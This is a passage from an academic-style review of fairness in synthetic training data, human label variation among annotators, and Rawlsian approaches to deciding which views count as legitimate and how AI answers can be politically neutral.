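Another decision is which stand-in value to use for a person's group. If DECAF treats everyone as a member of Group A when it generates ratings, 37.5% of Group B are rated suitable. If it draws the stand-in at random in proportion to the groups' sizes, 34.5% of Group B and about 49% of Group A are rated suitable. Both datasets satisfy fairness through unawareness. Van Breugel and colleagues say that choosing the value requires background knowledge of the task and the bias.

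They tested DECAF on the Adult records, with gender as the protected attribute. A model trained on the original records gave favourable predictions to men and women at rates that differed by 0.180. With DECAF's uncorrected data, the gap was 0.198. Removing the arrows for unawareness cut the gap to 0.054, and removing those for demographic parity cut it to 0.001. Accuracy, measured as the chance that the model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner (0.5 is guesswork), fell from 0.781 without correction to 0.765 with unawareness and 0.672 with demographic parity.

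The drop in accuracy is hard to interpret because the test used the uncorrected records. If those records are wrong, a model that departs from them may be closer to the truth. Van Breugel and colleagues examined this possibility in a second experiment, where they took real credit data and marked some applicants from one ethnic group, chosen at random, as rejected. DECAF removed most of the effect, and models trained on its data predicted the original decisions better than models trained on data from an earlier fair generator. But the researchers could make this comparison because they had added the bias themselves, whereas a bank with biased records has no unbiased version to check against.

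Krchova and colleagues, who work for a company that sells synthetic data, do not use the causal diagram. They shift women's estimated chances of a high income until their distribution matches that of men, and a setting from 0 to 1 controls how far the shift goes. On real Adult records, the average gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.094 at half strength and to 0.013 at full strength. The same ranking measure fell from 0.929 on the original records to 0.911 and then 0.889. Their method treats the men's figures as the correct level, although the two groups could also be made equal at other levels.

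Both methods were built for tables with a column for each attribute. Van Breugel and van der Schaar point out that no single pixel in a photograph records a person's ethnicity. A short story has no column for each attribute either. Someone who commissions a thousand stories about doctors can decide how many of the doctors are women, but if the women's stories turn out more alike than the men's, there is no arrow in a causal graph to remove.

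### Equal fidelity across groups

A hospital that wants synthetic patient records for teaching may want them to resemble real records equally well for every group, without correcting anything in the real data. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) develops a standard for this case. The researchers assume that the real data is sound and ask whether some groups lose more than others when synthetic data replaces it.

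Let u(real, k) be how well the real data serves some purpose for group k, such as training an accurate classifier, and u(syn, k) how well the synthetic data serves it. The loss for group k is L(k) = u(real, k) − u(syn, k). A generator meets the standard if

|L(k) − L(s)| ≤ τ for every pair of groups k and s

where τ is the tolerance that somebody has chosen. A perfect copy always meets it, even if the classifier is less accurate for one group than for another, because the real data would have led to the same difference.

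Generators copy data imperfectly, and Andrey and colleagues traced why the errors are larger for some groups than for others. A generator has fewer examples to learn from when a group is small. It may also be too simple to capture the patterns in one group but adequate for those in another. Methods that protect privacy by adding random noise can obscure a small group more than a large one.

A test of the effect used nearly 490,000 US census records, with about ten times as many white people as Black people. It compared how often each pair of characteristics occurred together in the real and the synthetic data, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 100 is no overlap. When AIM, one of the better generators, ran without privacy noise, the average error was 3.2 for white men and 3.5 for white women, but 12.0 for Black men and 11.2 for Black women. Training a separate generator for each of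 the four groups reduced the errors for Black men and women to about 3, though it barely helped under the strictest privacy setting.

Separate generators could also worsen results. With another method, they reduced a classifier's loss in performance for white men from 5.4 to 2.7 points but increased it for Black men from 6.1 to 8.3, even though the synthetic records of Black men had become much more faithful to the originals. A publisher therefore has to check how well the data works for its intended use, as well as how closely it resembles the original.

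Equal fidelity and correction can require opposite things. For the hiring records, a faithful generator keeps Group B at 30%, and moving the group to 50% introduces a large error for that group only. Andrey and colleagues leave correction to whoever trains the final model, whereas van Breugel and colleagues want the publisher to be responsible for it. The fidelity test is still useful to people who favour correction, because they want to change certain relationships and preserve the rest, and a generator that distorts everything else about Group B wouldn't suit their purpose either.

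### Nobody agrees on the just counterfactual

We can't say what the managers' ratings would have been in a just society without knowing how many people in Group B would have gone to university and whether they would have wanted these jobs. People who agree that the past was unjust can disagree about both questions. Friedler and colleagues draw on the economist John Roemer, who holds people accountable for their efforts and choices but not for the circumstances of their birth. On this view, much depends on when in a person's life opportunities should be equal. A college that wants to reward potential at birth would correct the same school records differently from one that wants to reward achievement at eighteen.

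Defenders of correction can reply that they don't need a complete picture of a just society. People with very different ideals may agree that a manager shouldn't mark down an applicant because of their group, and that agreement is enough to justify correcting the data for that one effect. They can add that leaving the records alone also assumes either that the measurements are trustworthy or that their faults don't matter for this use.

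The reply works well for narrow corrections. It is much weaker for demographic parity, because removing the influence of degrees requires a view about universities as well as managers. Even the narrow correction does not settle whether Group B was underrated or Group A was overrated.

### Correcting a figure without its cause

Another objection is that even if people agreed on an ideal, they couldn't work out what to do from it. In political philosophy, ideal theory means describing a perfectly just society and then judging the real one by its distance from that standard. The survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) finds that most definitions of algorithmic fairness follow this approach. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) argues that using it naively leads to bad decisions.

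One example comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. If a just society would pay no attention to race, then ending affirmative action appears to bring the real society closer to justice, although it removes a remedy for past discrimination. Another example comes from graduate admissions in computer science. Researchers required an algorithm to favour men and women equally often without giving it anyone's gender. The algorithm gave extra credit to applicants whose files resembled those of women, for instance because they wanted to study human-computer interaction. The overall figures were equal, but women in that field benefited while women who applied to fields such as machine learning, where there were fewest of them, lost out.

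Such a correction fails because it treats every gap alike. A dataset with both groups at 50% looks the same whether Group B's lower ratings came from prejudiced managers or unequal schooling. If managers are prejudiced, the company can act on that directly. If the cause is unequal schooling, the company may still owe applicants something, but other institutions share the responsibility.

DECAF answers part of this objection, because its user has to draw a diagram of the causes and specify which influence to remove. However, the diagram covers only the variables in the records, and doesn't show who is responsible for a cause or what will happen after the company starts using the model. DECAF also evaluates fairness on a fixed population P. Once applicants learn what the company rewards, some will study different subjects or apply elsewhere, and P will change. The experiments on DECAF and on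 Krchova and colleagues' method end with the predictions, so they provide no evidence about these later effects.

Fazelpour and Lipton would keep ideals but treat each one as a hypothesis about how to fix a particular problem, and revise it if the fix doesn't work. A company could train a model on the records with Group B at 37.5%, follow what happens to the people it hires and rejects, and then reconsider the figure. This takes years of monitoring, but people can act without first agreeing on what a perfect society would be.

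### Political choices that look like settings

Jacobsen (2025), in *Machine Learning, Synthetic Data, and the Politics of Difference*, examines how Datagen, a company that sold synthetic images of people and closed in 2024, described its product. Datagen advised customers to "reflect the task, not the world", arguing that the world is biased and models shouldn't be. Its list of things to balance included ethnicities, ages, genders, lighting scenarios and types of smartphone camera. Its catalogue offered seven ethnicities, among them "mediterranean" and "north_european". Jacobsen objects that a list like this makes race one more value to adjust, like lighting, and detaches it from the history that makes it matter.

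*Generating reality and silencing debate* (Helm, Lipp and Pujadas, 2024) argues that collecting data involves dealing with people who can refuse or protest, while generating it moves the same ethical questions into companies' data science departments, where few outsiders can take part. If a company then advertises the result as unbiased, the matter can appear closed. Fazelpour and Lipton report a similar case from hiring software, where the company Pymetrics relied on a single measure of parity and described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias".

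These critics show how a political choice can go unnoticed, though they don't measure how often it does. Generated data could make the choice easier to see. DECAF's user has to specify which arrows to remove and what stand-in to use, and Krchova and colleagues' method sets the strength of the correction with a number. A company that trains on its old files may never have written down a comparable decision. But outsiders benefit from a record of these decisions only if the company publishes it, and they can change the outcome only if somebody has to answer their objections.

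### One dataset for each conception of fairness

Since people disagree about the right correction, a publisher could release several versions of a dataset. Van Breugel and van der Schaar suggest publishing synthetic datasets with different fairness constraints, or publishing the generator so that users can make their own. DECAF needs only one trained generator to produce every version. The company in the example could release its hiring data with Group B at 30%, 37.5% and 50%, and explain the assumption behind each figure.

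Publishing the uncorrected data alongside the corrected versions would make the disagreement visible, but it undermines the main reason for correcting data at the source. Van Breugel and colleagues designed their definition for users who care only about performance. They observe that such a user would choose one of the most biased Adult datasets, because those score best against the original records. A publisher who offers the uncorrected version therefore leaves the decision to the people it didn't trust to make it. If it leaves that version out, it is again deciding which conceptions of fairness are acceptable. The applicants, who have the most at stake, don't choose in either case.

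Having several datasets also doesn't settle what to do when there is only one model, because mixing the versions gives an average that neither side proposed. If each department of a company picks its own version, the company ends up with the inconsistency that Jordon and colleagues hoped a single corrected dataset would prevent.

The proposal is more convincing as a way to find out where the disagreement matters. The company could train one model on each version and run all three on the same applicants. Many applicants would probably get the same answer from every model, so the dispute about fairness wouldn't affect their outcome. The others would be hired under one assumption and rejected under another. The company could identify these applicants and have someone decide their cases openly and give reasons.

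## When disagreement between annotators is worth keeping

Each applicant in the hiring example had a single rating. If ten managers had rated each applicant, they would sometimes have disagreed, and the company would have had to decide whether to store all ten ratings or only the most common one. Developers face the same decision whenever several annotators label the same text or image. For decades, most developers kept the most common label and treated the others as mistakes.

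In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between people who are giving their best judgment. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the answers can't all be right. Some differences between labels are mistakes, though, so a developer has to find out what caused each difference.

### Four causes of the same split

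Suppose ten annotators judge whether three chatbot replies are acceptable. One reply is a joke about a religion, one repeats a false medical claim that many people believe, and one is accurate but rude. Each time, six annotators accept the reply and four reject it.

Annotators may disagree because some were careless and misread the instructions, clicked the wrong button or stopped paying attention. The item may also be ambiguous. A joke could be mocking believers or mocking people who are prejudiced against them, and the same annotator might read it differently on different days. Annotators can also hold different factual beliefs. Those who accept a medical claim may think it is true, while agreeing with everyone else that a chatbot shouldn't mislead patients. A rude reply could divide annotators over values alone, because some think a chatbot owes its users courtesy and others care only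 whether the answer is right.

Annotators can disagree about a single reply for several reasons. They may disagree about whether a joke mocks believers, and those who agree that it does may still disagree about whether that is acceptable. Developers can't tell these disagreements apart from the votes alone, so they need other evidence.

| Cause | When the same person labels the item again | Reasons the person gives | Pattern across people and items |
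|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The answer may change | None, or none that fit the item | Fast answers, or one answer for everything |
| Ambiguous item | Many people change their answers | Different readings of the same words | Concentrated on certain items |
| Different factual beliefs | The answer is stable, but evidence may change it | A claim that someone could check | May follow expertise or sources of information |
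| Normative disagreement | The answer is stable even when the facts are agreed | Different values, or different weights on the same values | May follow religion, politics or experience |

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give a statistical account of some of these differences. They model the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t as

label(i, j, t) = f( μ(j) + δ(i, j), β(j), ρ(i), σ(i, j, t) )

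Here μ(j) is the reading of item j that people share, and δ(i, j) is annotator i's lasting departure from it. The term β(j) is the item's ambiguity, ρ(i) is a general tendency of the annotator, such as missing sarcasm, and σ(i, j, t) is a momentary slip.

Asking annotators the same question twice helps separate these terms. In one of the researchers' illustrations, an annotator marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true and later, by mistake, as false. Two annotators change their minds about whether "Oh, that's just perfect" is offensive, because the sentence is ambiguous. One annotator always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive, another never does, and both stand by their answers on review, so they are applying different standards.

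Annotators' stated reasons are more useful than repeat labels or group patterns for telling factual beliefs from values. Repeat labels can't separate the two, because someone who believes a medical myth will probably give the same answer next month and defend it, as will someone with a moral conviction. Group patterns are also ambiguous, since members of a group can share factual beliefs as well as values. But if an annotator writes "this treatment works", a doctor can check the claim, and the developer can show the annotator the evidence and ask again. If the annotator now agrees that the claim is false but still accepts the reply, the remaining disagreement is about what a chatbot should do.

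*VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a dataset that combines repeat judgments with reasons. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer. Two months later they reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. Their agreement was 0.35 at first, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.50 after they rejected some of their own labels, and to 0.69 after review by the other annotators. The second increase is harder to interpret, because a group that removes the answers it rejects will agree more even if some of those answers were reasonable.

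Chew and colleagues reanalysed these labels. On ambiguous items, the odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high as on other items. This result is partly circular, because they used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous items. But annotators were somewhat less likely to reject their own earlier labels on these items, which suggests that many of the departures were considered judgments.

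### Ten annotators who split six to four

If a developer keeps only the majority label, the joke that six out of ten people accepted gets the same label as a joke that all ten accepted. Let q be the probability that a model assigns to "acceptable". Training on the majority label minimises −log q, which pushes q towards 1. A soft label records the shares instead, 60% acceptable and 40% unacceptable, and training then minimises

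−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.6. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) describes the effect of majority labels as false confidence about cases that are ambiguous.

The loss is greater when the same people are outvoted every time. Suppose the four annotators who rejected the joke share a standard that leads them to disagree with the other six on 1,000 jokes. The majority labels match the six's judgments on all 1,000, so 60% of the annotators determine all of the labels.

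A developer can train on soft labels without changing the training program. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) explains how to do this by drawing one annotator's vote at random as the label for each item in each pass through the data. In the example, the label is 1 ("acceptable") with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The size of each adjustment depends on the difference between q, the model's predicted probability of "acceptable", and the label. On average, this difference is 0.6(q − 1) + 0.4q = q − 0.6, the same as with the soft label.

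Keeping the full shares of votes can help even a developer who only wants the most common answer. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) compared models trained on those shares with models trained on new majority labels. On a set of ambiguous images, the models trained on shares were 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points more accurate at predicting the majority's answer. The gain was smaller on ordinary handwritten digits, where people rarely disagree.

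A soft label doesn't record how each annotator voted. A label of 60% could come from two firmly opposed camps or from ten people who were all unsure. Keeping a separate label for each annotator preserves this information, and a developer can still compute the majority or the shares later. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) cites an extensive 2025 comparison in which soft labels and separate labels both outperformed more complex methods. It also points out that the measures in that comparison reward a model for matching the spread of opinion rather than for making good decisions, such as whether to show or block a joke that a filter scores at 0.6.

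Separate labels also make it possible to model individual annotators. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) presents a model that predicts how offensive a particular person would find a text, using their demographic details and survey answers. It was 22% better than the baseline at predicting individual ratings and 33% better at predicting how much people would differ. It did about as well when given only a person's race, opinion of toxic content online and social media use. A moderator could use such a model to find posts that most people would accept but the targeted group would not.

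### How far a group predicts a judgment

Two datasets from Google researchers show how much annotators' backgrounds matter. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), annotators judged conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part, 123 annotators in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations on 16 safety questions. After the researchers removed 19 annotators for poor work, each conversation had 104 ratings, compared with three to five in most datasets. A rating counted as "unsafe" if the annotator answered "yes" to any question about a danger. Of the 36,400 ratings, just over 60% were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure. In another part, annotators in India and the United States rated 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each.

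Safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. In most of these, the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe". Expert labels and labels from a large, varied crowd therefore can't substitute for each other, though the comparison doesn't show who was right.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responds cheerfully. Of the 104 annotators, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among Black annotators, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White annotators. This is a large gap, but annotators within each group also gave different answers.

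Across all the conversations, a statistical model using only the identity of the annotator and the conversation accounted for 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%, so group membership adds little once the individual is known. Without information about individuals, these variables accounted for 28.1%, but some of that is due to the phases, which didn't all use the same conversations. The strength of the demographic signal also varies by task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a weak signal in DICES and stronger ones in ratings of toxic posts and of conversations between doctors and patients.

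Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, built DIVE to study how people judge generated images. They chose 1,000 prompt-image pairs, favouring those on which trained safety raters had disagreed, so these images probably divide people more than ordinary ones do. After quality checks they had 637 annotators from the United States and the United Kingdom, in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each rated about 50 images on a five-point scale, once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others.

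The probability that a woman gave a higher score for harm to herself than a man did was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for Black annotators compared with White annotators, and 0.503 for the youngest compared with the oldest. For harm to others, these probabilities fell to 0.52, 0.53 and 0.502. All the differences were statistically significant but small, and a person's group is a weak predictor of how that person will rate an image.

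Rastogi and colleagues also used a ratio from *GRASP* (2023) to compare agreement within each group to the group's agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders.

| Group in DIVE | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| All Black annotators | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
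| Black, aged 18–27 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| White, aged 18–27 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| East Asian, aged 44 and over | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

Young Black annotators were the most cohesive group, but their agreement of 0.33 was far from 1. Older East Asian annotators agreed with each other less than with annotators outside their group. The East Asian category included people listed as Middle Eastern, which may have contributed to this.

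Even when individuals differ only slightly, a developer's choice of annotators can change the labels. Rastogi and colleagues simulated five-person panels from each demographic group and compared them with panels of people outside that group. Among the 450 images selected for possible bias, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black annotators usually flagged 24 to 28 that the outside panels usually passed. Trained safety raters also missed many of the bias problems that the diverse crowd of annotators identified. The researchers didn't know these raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't tell whether background or training was responsible.

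### Noise passed off as pluralism

If half the annotators in a project clicked at random, their labels would vary a lot, and a developer could present that variation as a range of perspectives. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) observes that work on label variation tends to overlook that noise and real differences of opinion occur together. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to tell sincere disagreement from error.

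Some common quality checks make the problem worse by penalising unusual opinions. Homan and colleagues looked for annotators who disagreed with others unusually often, and Rastogi and colleagues flagged people who chose "not harmful" very often. A lazy annotator can look like this, but so can a sincere one with an uncommon view. Both teams reviewed the flagged people by hand before removing anyone. Checks that don't depend on a contested opinion are safer, such as the time someone spends on an item or their answer to an obviously harmless test image. (DIVE used a photo of an Irish dog.)

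*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) introduces a statistical method for removing careless labels while keeping disagreement between groups. The method assumes that each group has one true answer to every item, which its members give unless they are answering carelessly. It estimates each person's reliability and each group's answers together. It gives less weight to the labels of someone who often departs from the rest of their group, but keeps a group's answer when the whole group departs from the majority.

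In simulations, the method's estimates of reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a method that assumes one right answer for everybody. When a minority made up 30% of the annotators, the first method recovered its answers 92% of the time with five labels per item. When the minority made up 10%, the same accuracy required more than 15 labels per item.

The simulated data fit the method's assumption, so real data is a harder test. For politeness, models trained on the cleaned labels predicted each group's answers better than models trained on the raw labels. For offensiveness, cleaning made no significant difference. Ivey and colleagues think this is because disagreement about offensiveness didn't follow group lines. For example, some people object to an encouraging sentence if it contains a swear word.

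The method reduces but doesn't remove the risk of mistaking noise for pluralism. It overestimated disagreement when the simulated groups agreed on almost everything. It can also misclassify a sincere dissenter within a group as careless, which would be a serious problem in data like DIVE, where members of most groups agreed with each other only slightly more than with outsiders. A developer who says that a split reflects different values should therefore have some direct evidence, for instance from asking a sample of annotators again and collecting their reasons.

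### Two arguments for keeping disagreement

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should preserve human label variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). They first argue that much disagreement isn't error. They cite research on two datasets of preferences between chatbot answers, in which over 30% of the examples contained disagreement and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure error. They then claim that this variation expresses people's different values and that annotation is an important way for those values to reach a model. Merging the labels into one prevents this. Finally, they argue that losing some people's values has consequences for society because language models now influence many people's decisions and political beliefs. They conclude that developers should plan to preserve variation from the start, even at extra cost, instead of keeping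 it only when it improves performance.

These premises support keeping variation as a means of representing people's values, but not for its own sake. If labels matter because they express values, that gives no reason to keep a vote that rests only on a medical mistake. Someone could defend keeping variation for its own sake by adding a premise about respect, that developers owe the people they consult a record of their answers even when those answers change nothing. Xu and colleagues offer a useful model for such a record in the way a court issues one binding ruling and also publishes the dissenting opinions. Similarly, a developer could let a filter accept the joke and keep the four objections, with their reasons, in the dataset. The researchers concede that nobody can yet reliably separate variation from error, so a developer who follows their advice will keep some of both.

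Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that disagreement contributes to knowledge. People with different training and experience know different things, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes. People who have worked together to understand and resist the mistreatment of a group may recognise harms that others miss. Disagreement also gives people a reason to look for evidence and examine the other side's, and learning that well-informed people disagree is a reason to be less confident. Majority voting loses many of these benefits, and annotators who work alone never exchange reasons. Developers who suppress relevant disagreement without justification therefore risk building systems that are less accurate and less fair.

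This argument also applies to questions that have a correct answer. Fazelpour and Fleisher give the example of an evaluator who sees a privacy risk in a model's output because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with it. Her colleagues don't see the risk, so a majority vote would discard her warning.

Fazelpour and Fleisher say that not every minority position is worth keeping. For the medical claim, their reasons favour keeping an outvoted doctor's objection and giving little weight to people who repeat a rumour, however many there are. For the joke, their reasons favour finding people who have thought hard about religious prejudice, because belonging to a group doesn't by itself give someone an understanding of it. Agreement within groups was low in DIVE, which is another reason not to treat one member as speaking for the rest.

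Much of the benefit they describe comes from people exchanging reasons, and isolated votes contain no reasons. A soft label of 60% and 40% keeps the warning that people disagree but not what they could have learned from each other. The argument therefore supports having annotators explain their answers or respond to each other's at least as much as it supports storing more votes.

It helps less with the rude reply. The four who want courtesy may know something about how rudeness affects users, but they may simply have different priorities. If so, the reason to keep their votes must be that their values deserve representation, as Xu and colleagues hold. But an annotator who accepts the joke because they despise the religion is also expressing a value, so anyone who relies on this reason needs a way to decide which values a dataset may leave out.

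## Which views count as legitimate

No serious proposal for representing people's values in training data includes every view. Overton pluralism, which presents the range of reasonable views in one answer, needs a list of those views. A dataset that mirrors public opinion needs a rule for handling opinions that only a handful of people hold or that call for violence.

The best-known attempt to draw such a line comes from the American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002). In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asked how one country's laws could fairly bind people who disagree deeply about religion and morality.

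### Reasonable disagreement and overlapping consensus

Rawls expected free people to keep disagreeing even when they are honest and well informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* lists his six causes of this disagreement, which he called the burdens of judgment. Evidence is often complex and conflicting. People who agree on which considerations matter can weigh them differently. Moral concepts are vague in hard cases. A person's whole life affects how they assess evidence and values. There are often good considerations on both sides, and no institution has room for every value. For example, someone who nursed a parent through months of pain and someone whose disabled friend felt pressure to die may read the same studies of assisted dying and never agree.

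"Reasonable" is a technical term here. Reasonable people offer others fair terms for living together and keep to them if the others do too, even when this goes against their own interests. They also accept the burdens of judgment, so they won't use the power of the state to impose their own comprehensive doctrine, meaning their full view of religion, morality and how to live. By this definition, a person who is certain that every other religion is false can still be reasonable, but someone who wants to take away other people's right to vote is unreasonable, however polite and well-read they are.

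Reasonable people can't base their laws on any single doctrine, because those who hold other doctrines couldn't be expected to accept it. Rawls hoped instead for an overlapping consensus, in which each group supports the same basic principles for its own reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives the example of the Second Vatican Council, which declared in 1965 that everyone has a right to religious freedom and based it on human dignity as revealed by God. An atheist can defend the same right without appealing to revelation. Such a consensus is more stable than a truce, which may end when one side becomes strong enough to break it. Its principles come from ideas that Rawls found in democratic institutions, not from averaging the doctrines. These ideas are that citizens are free and equal and should live together on fair terms.

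### From laws to AI models

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) applied these ideas to AI. The paper is about principles for AI in general, but its argument extends to the training data for widely used models.

Rawls's argument starts from lasting disagreement about values. Gabriel adds that people would go on disagreeing even if someone discovered the true moral theory, because evidence and argument would not convince everybody. A critic can accept this but deny that it matters, since a model that leaves out a true principle because some people reject it may end up with false ones. Defenders of Rawls reply that other considerations can limit how we pursue the truth. Courts, for example, don't force spouses to testify against each other, even though their testimony might be useful.

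The argument also depends on the claim that training a widely used model on one doctrine imposes it on people who reject it. Gabriel warns that with powerful technologies this could lead to domination. One objection is that a company, unlike a state, can't imprison people for ignoring its chatbot, and users who dislike one chatbot can try another. Rawls's duty to justify political decisions in terms that others can accept falls mainly on judges, officials and candidates, and on citizens when they vote. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) says that public reason doesn't apply to "media of any kind". Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on Woke AI* makes a similar point about a Dutch authority that wanted to curb voting advice from chatbots. Europeans read openly partisan newspapers, so it's unclear why chatbots should have to be more neutral.

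In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argues that norms of justice, including a standard of public justification, apply to AI in certain contexts. A model that helps a welfare office decide claims is a clear candidate, because the office uses state power. The case for applying these norms to a general chatbot has to rest on its influence. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, describes an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several models made people of all political leanings more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. Nobody had told the models to persuade anyone. Newspapers influence voters too, but their readers usually know which side the paper is on. A chatbot's influence gives a company a good reason to be fair to its users, but it doesn't show that the company has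 the same duty as a legislature.

If imposing a doctrine needs a justification, there must be principles that people with different doctrines can accept. Gabriel's most promising candidate is human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. However, rights against violence, which have wide support, give developers little guidance, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Gabriel also considers a review of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, which converged on terms such as "fairness" but not on their meaning. Companies wrote the largest share of the sets, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. He concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI "may be premature". *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* goes further, finding reasonable disagreement across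 most of politics and agreement only on a few very abstract points. A developer can't work out from an abstract principle such as "citizens are free and equal" how many answers about inheritance tax should favour the tax.

Critics also object that the word "reasonable" brings in liberal values. Rawls's reasonable citizens already accept that everyone is free and equal, so their agreement on liberal principles is unsurprising. Some religious critics call the result secularism presented as neutrality. Rawls's full list of requirements for a conception of justice that can make political power legitimate excludes even libertarianism, because libertarianism doesn't guarantee everyone the means to use their freedoms. A developer who used the whole list to decide which views count as legitimate would exclude a familiar position in American politics.

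The philosopher Joseph Raz objected to testing principles by whether everyone could accept them. If principles must be acceptable to people as they are, hardly any will pass, and a racist could veto a ban on discrimination. If they only have to be acceptable to idealised people, then that agreement adds nothing, and it would be simpler to call the principles true. The best defence of the test is to admit that the boundary it draws isn't neutral. Requiring people to live with others as equals is a moral position, but a much smaller one than a complete doctrine. A developer could adopt that requirement without adopting Rawls's views on the distribution of wealth.

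Finally, somebody has to apply the boundary. If a company's staff do it, they may replace a single view of the good society with a single view of acceptable opinion. Training a model to take one side on abortion excludes about half the people in some countries, while a boundary that admits both sides excludes far fewer. The staff would still decide every case near the line, however. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) therefore treats alignment as a problem of governance, in which affected communities need ways to contest such decisions. *A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) proposes that principles should come from fair processes. Public drafting could be one such process, but it takes power away from the developer only if the developer has to follow the result.

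### Four tests for a view held by 30% of a country

Suppose 30% of a country's people believe that an ethnic minority should not be allowed to vote or own land. The minority makes up 10% of the population, and the remaining 60% belong to the ethnic majority and support equal rights. A developer could decide whether this view belongs in the data based on its popularity, its factual accuracy, its respect for others' equal standing, or the other side's approval.

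If popularity were the test, a view held by 30% of people would probably count as legitimate. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to choose which positions to represent. If there are n people and room for k positions, every like-minded group of at least n/k people is guaranteed representation. With room for four positions, the threshold is 25%, so the view is guaranteed representation. With room for three, the threshold is 33.3%, and the view has no guarantee. The outcome depends on k, which is unrelated to the view's merits. Relying on popularity can also preserve injustice, because many past societies widely accepted practices that people now condemn. Gabriel warns that we may be making similar errors, so it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present opinion.

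Requiring factual accuracy rules out some arguments for the view. If its supporters say that the minority commits most of the country's crime, a developer can check the figures and reject the claim if it is false. But a supporter who concedes every fact can still say that the country belongs to the majority, which is a judgment about values that crime statistics can't refute.

A test of respect for others' equal standing directly excludes the view that a minority should lose its vote. Rawls's criterion of reciprocity asks whether those who propose a rule can reasonably expect others to accept it as free and equal citizens. It isn't enough that others can understand the reasons for the rule. In Rawls's example, the theologian Michael Servetus could understand why John Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake. Members of the minority could likewise understand why their neighbours want to take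 away their vote, but they have no reason, as equals, to agree. This test gives the clearest answer of the four, though only to someone who already accepts equality. It is less helpful when both sides appeal to equality, as they often do over affirmative action.

Judging an answer by whether the other side approves of it gives different results depending on who the other side is. Most of the minority would presumably reject an answer that treats their rights as an open question. The 60% might find the same answer fair, and they outnumber the minority six to one.

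Equal standing is therefore the only one of these tests that reliably excludes the view, and a developer who uses it should say openly that it is a moral standard. A pupil may still need to know what the view's supporters believe and why, and a researcher may want a model that predicts how the whole country will vote. The developer can include accurate descriptions of the view for these purposes without training the model to recommend the policy or present it as one respectable option among several.

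### Maximum equal approval

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that true political neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, but that developers can approximate it. Stray points out that a model trained never to change anyone's mind would have to hide good evidence whenever that evidence might persuade someone.

Under Stray's alternative, maximum equal approval, people on each side of a controversial question judge whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. The model should give the answer approved by the same percentage of people on both sides, with that percentage as high as possible. A later, more formal version by Stray and colleagues uses each side's average approval of an answer, s₁ and s₂, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering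 the other's. The rule picks the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|.

Suppose a developer tests four answers to a question about gun control, with these invented results:

| Answer | Supporters of gun control | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for gun control | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Gives one paragraph to each side | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Refuses to discuss it | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
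| Argues against gun control | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.29 |

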